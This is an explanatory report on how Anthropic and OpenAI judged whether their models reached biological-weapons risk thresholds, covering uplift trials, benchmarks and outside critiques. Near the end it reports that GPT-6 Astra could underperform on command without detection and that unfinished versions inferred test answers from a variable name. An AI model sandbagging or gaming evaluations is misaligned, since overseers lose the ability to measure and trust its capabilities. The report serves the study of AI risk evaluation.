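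That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either side of each average. If the internet group's true average were 12%, the ratio would be above 5, and if it were 38%, the ratio would be about 1.7. The upper bar is also odd because, as Ho and Berg point out, five times the internet group's 25% average is 125%. No model could have reached that ratio against this group unless scores could exceed 100%.

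Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the model. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors too. The experts could therefore see that the plans would fail, but Anthropic didn't think this was enough to clear the model. Some outside testers had told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

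Anthropic gave less weight to the 33 questions about weapons because it considered the experts' marking unreliable. On that test, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its two predecessors, which had each beaten the experts on 18 questions. A developer who trusted the marks would have concluded that Opus 4 was no improvement.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company wasn't certain that the model posed a severe risk but couldn't rule out that it would help "a novice terrorist". Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, had a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial, and Anthropic released it at the same time under its ordinary safeguards.

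### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. It treated the model as High, its threshold for help to novices, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp", and that several small improvements could together cross the threshold even if none looked alarming alone.

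The test scores alone don't explain why OpenAI treated this model as High. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, where even GPT-4o beat the average human score. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of the system card, finds that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier without treating it as High. On questions about tacit knowledge, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%), but none reached 80%, the score for giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

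OpenAI also relied on experts' impressions. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of its model that did not refuse dangerous requests, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be especially useful to graduate students, and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, because the model made mistakes that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

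The people the specialists expected to gain most therefore fall between novice and expert, where neither company has a threshold. The specialists were also guessing what novices could do. Trials would have been better evidence, but few developers ran them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. OpenAI later also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

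### Models had already passed most virologists

By the time of these decisions, models had been outscoring virologists on the VCT for more than a year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google releases Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that outscores 75% of virologists |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also beats the virologists' average, under its ordinary safeguards |
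| April 2025 | SecureBio and its partners publish the VCT, and o3 outscores 94% of virologists |
| May 2025 | Anthropic treats the novice threshold as reached for Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats it as reached for ChatGPT agent |

In its simplest form, the argument that danger arrives while experts can still judge the models implies that a model will give novices dangerous help at about the time it matches a specialist. On written troubleshooting, a model passed the median virologist 15 months before any developer treated the novice threshold as reached. By the time developers took the first precautions, an individual virologist was no longer better than the leading models at this task.

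The dates of the decisions show when developers began to have doubts, but the danger may have begun earlier or later. If it began after July 2025, models were even further ahead of virologists by then. If it began earlier, their lead was smaller, but developers did not notice the danger when it began. The order fits the argument only if models gave novices significant help before February 2024, which hardly anyone believes.

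Despite the virologists' low scores, specialists still found serious faults in the models' output. Deloitte's graders identified critical errors in every participant's plan, and OpenAI's experts found mistakes that would have delayed a user by months. Choosing every correct statement on a very hard question is a different task from spotting that a long plan would fail. In mid-2025, specialists working as a group, with a rubric and several days, could apparently still spot failing plans, though nobody could confirm their verdicts by carrying out the plans.

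Specialists also had a smaller role in the decisions than the one described in the argument, which is to verify that a model gives significant help. In both cases they found signs of help mixed with serious errors, and the companies acted because they couldn't show that the help was insignificant. OpenAI was still in this position 14 months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats the model as High as a precaution and adds that laboratory trials may still change the conclusion.

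A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached a threshold differs from one that a company treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but Anthropic reserved the right to remove them from Opus 4 if further tests showed that it had not reached the threshold. A precautionary decision is also much weaker evidence that a model can help novices do something new.

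### Anthropic's growing doubt about the expert threshold

Anthropic has never judged that a model crossed its expert threshold, now called CB-2, but it has become less confident.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | "Still far" from the threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not crossed, though benchmarks alone could not rule it out |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not crossed |
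| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |

Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026, so the last three rows refer to a different definition from the first three. The new wording could explain some of the change in confidence, though the models also improved a great deal.

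For Opus 4, Anthropic relied partly on one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who questioned the model for two days. The specialist found that it gave some uplift in at least one place, but no more than an earlier model had. Opus 4 also scored below the rule-out bar on four of six computational tasks.

Another, less reassuring test consisted of questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, but Opus 4 scored 45%. Anthropic didn't treat this as crossing a threshold because nobody had yet measured how experts would score or determined which score would be worrying. It compared Opus 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 41%, and saw no large jump. Anthropic warned that comparing each model only with the previous one could hide a gradual crossing.

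Six months later, benchmarks were no longer enough for Anthropic to reach its conclusions about biology and automated AI research. *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), a blog post about Anthropic's document of that name, reports that the company had to use expert judgment and internal surveys. By then, Anthropic's tests for the upper threshold also included an uplift trial in virology and red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 Anthropic listed a second trial, on creative biology.

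The main evidence on Mythos Preview concerned its judgment rather than its knowledge. In a trial with doctoral biologists, the model raised their scores, but none of their written plans was fully viable. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card, lists other weaknesses that Anthropic weighed. The model tended to over-engineer its designs, ranked infeasible plans too highly and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert.

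### Significant uplift without a crossing

In June 2026 Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but thought it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

The two statements are compatible because CB-2 requires a model to replace a scarce specialist, not just help a team. But this distinction is hard to apply to some of the evidence. According to *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an online summary of the card, teams of general biologists with Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists in a paper-based tabletop exercise. The model seems to have replaced specialists there, but those specialists may not have been among the few hundred best in the world, and a good plan on paper doesn't show that a team could build and deploy a weapon.

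Anthropic strengthened its safeguards without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. It gave Fable 5 wider filters on biological questions because, it said, the biology research abilities of this class of model posed "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complains that the filters send users to the older Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions. Anthropic conceded that the filters were stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false alarms. It kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September.

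Anthropic handled uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, when it could not rule out that its model had reached the novice threshold, it treated the threshold as reached. In 2026, when it was uncertain about the expert threshold, it judged that the model had not crossed it. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement bias such judgments towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. This is a fair criticism of the label, but Anthropic had already applied extra safeguards, which would be the main purpose of a warning level.

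### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and judged it High but not Critical in biology. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated what the model would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer.

| Test for High | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
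| Faults in published methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four test results as above the threshold. The tacit-knowledge result is above it only because of the adjustment, which adds the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI thinks this test and the one on unpublished methods may be too easy for current models, and it may retire both. That would leave one result clearly above the threshold and one clearly below. The result below the threshold isn't very reassuring, because Astra scored about the same on that test as the median expert, whose score OpenAI put at 42% in 2025.

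Three of the four tests for Critical are new and use measurements that scientists had made but not published. The model is given some of the data, predicts the rest, and is scored on how close its predictions are to the real results.

| Test for Critical | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered versions of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
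| How viruses and host cells interact | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Experiments have already established the correct answers to these questions, so no specialist has to judge whether a model's answers are right. This makes the approach one of the better ways to test a model on questions whose answers can't be looked up. OpenAI's thresholds still depend on opinion, because it set them for the three new tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes setting the thresholds as difficult and calls them preliminary.

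The conclusion that Astra is not Critical also assumes that a model can't do much to help an expert make a novel threat if it does badly on these predictions. OpenAI names creative ideas as another bottleneck, but all four tests concern design. An expert who already had good design software might gain more from a model's ideas or its help with failed experiments, and Astra could provide these while failing all four tests.

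An older test that OpenAI is retiring shows how such measurements can go wrong. The model had to pick the one protein in a group of five that bound to its target. Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%, both below the 20% expected from random guessing, so the scores are a poor measure of how much biology the models know. OpenAI also noticed that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out from a variable name that each group had only one right answer.

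OpenAI also reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught. A finding that a model is below a threshold depends on the model having tried, though this result doesn't suggest that Astra held back on the biology tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* describes a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for the life sciences. This version does better than the ordinary one on beneficial biological work. OpenAI also rated it High and below Critical, although a model built for biology might be expected to reach the expert threshold sooner.

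### Why novel threats are harder to judge

Anthropic defines CB-2 by expertise that perhaps a few hundred people have. A model that could replace these experts would be dangerous because there are so few of them, but their scarcity also makes the model hard to evaluate, since they are the best judges of whether it can replace them. Each time a developer finishes a new model, it needs several of these experts, from different fields, who have days to spare and who have security clearance or can otherwise be trusted with the material.

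When there is no existing work to compare a new design with, the grader has to reason from similar cases. The grader may then reject a workable design because it looks unfamiliar, or approve one that would fail for a reason nobody has seen before.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem with its creative biology questions. Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is a good reason if the attacker is a novice, but a well-funded team with a laboratory could test several of the answers. The model's real usefulness to the attackers the expert threshold covers may therefore lie between the two figures.

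Nobody could acceptably create a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works, although such a test would settle the matter. Researchers can use harmless stand-ins at both thresholds. For a known weapon, the stand-in can be an established procedure of similar difficulty, such as producing a harmless virus, but for a novel weapon it has to involve a real discovery. Researchers could ask expert teams to design a harmless organism with some new property, give half of the teams a model, and measure in the laboratory what they made. Such a trial could take many months, so a newer model might come out before it ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5.

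### Outside criticism

Ho and Berg's main complaint about the 2025 decisions is that readers had to take them on trust. Companies did not publish their rubrics or explain where their thresholds came from, and they had an incentive to find less risk than there was. In its card for Opus 4, Anthropic partly answers this complaint by saying that some results are too sensitive to publish but that outside testers receive the complete assessment. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary, but argue that publishing basic facts, such as the highest possible score in a trial, would help readers without helping attackers. They still think the precautions for Opus 4 were largely justified.

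*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examines the expert threshold, CB-2. The reviewers agree that the model probably hasn't crossed it, but they think evidence this limited wouldn't be enough for more powerful models. Most of the evidence comes from the subjective judgments of possibly fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers know of no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026. They want more experts and more automated tests, since expert grading may become too slow as models improve.

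The reviewers also suspect that one automated test, on the design of biological sequences, did not bring out the model's full ability. The human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (units of text), which the reviewers price at $50. At the wages they quote, $150 to $250 an hour, the human time would cost 6 to 15 times as much, although the model could also use a powerful processor. The reviewers themselves estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. A cost comparison can't show whether a larger budget would have raised the model's score. Anthropic could find out by running the test with several budgets and publishing the results, as the reviewers suggest.

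The reviewers' most serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. The company's own uncertainty makes this omission harder to defend. Readers cannot check a verdict that depends on a few experts' opinions of material that nobody can publish. The reviewers propose that an independent assessor see the confidential evidence, question the company and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.
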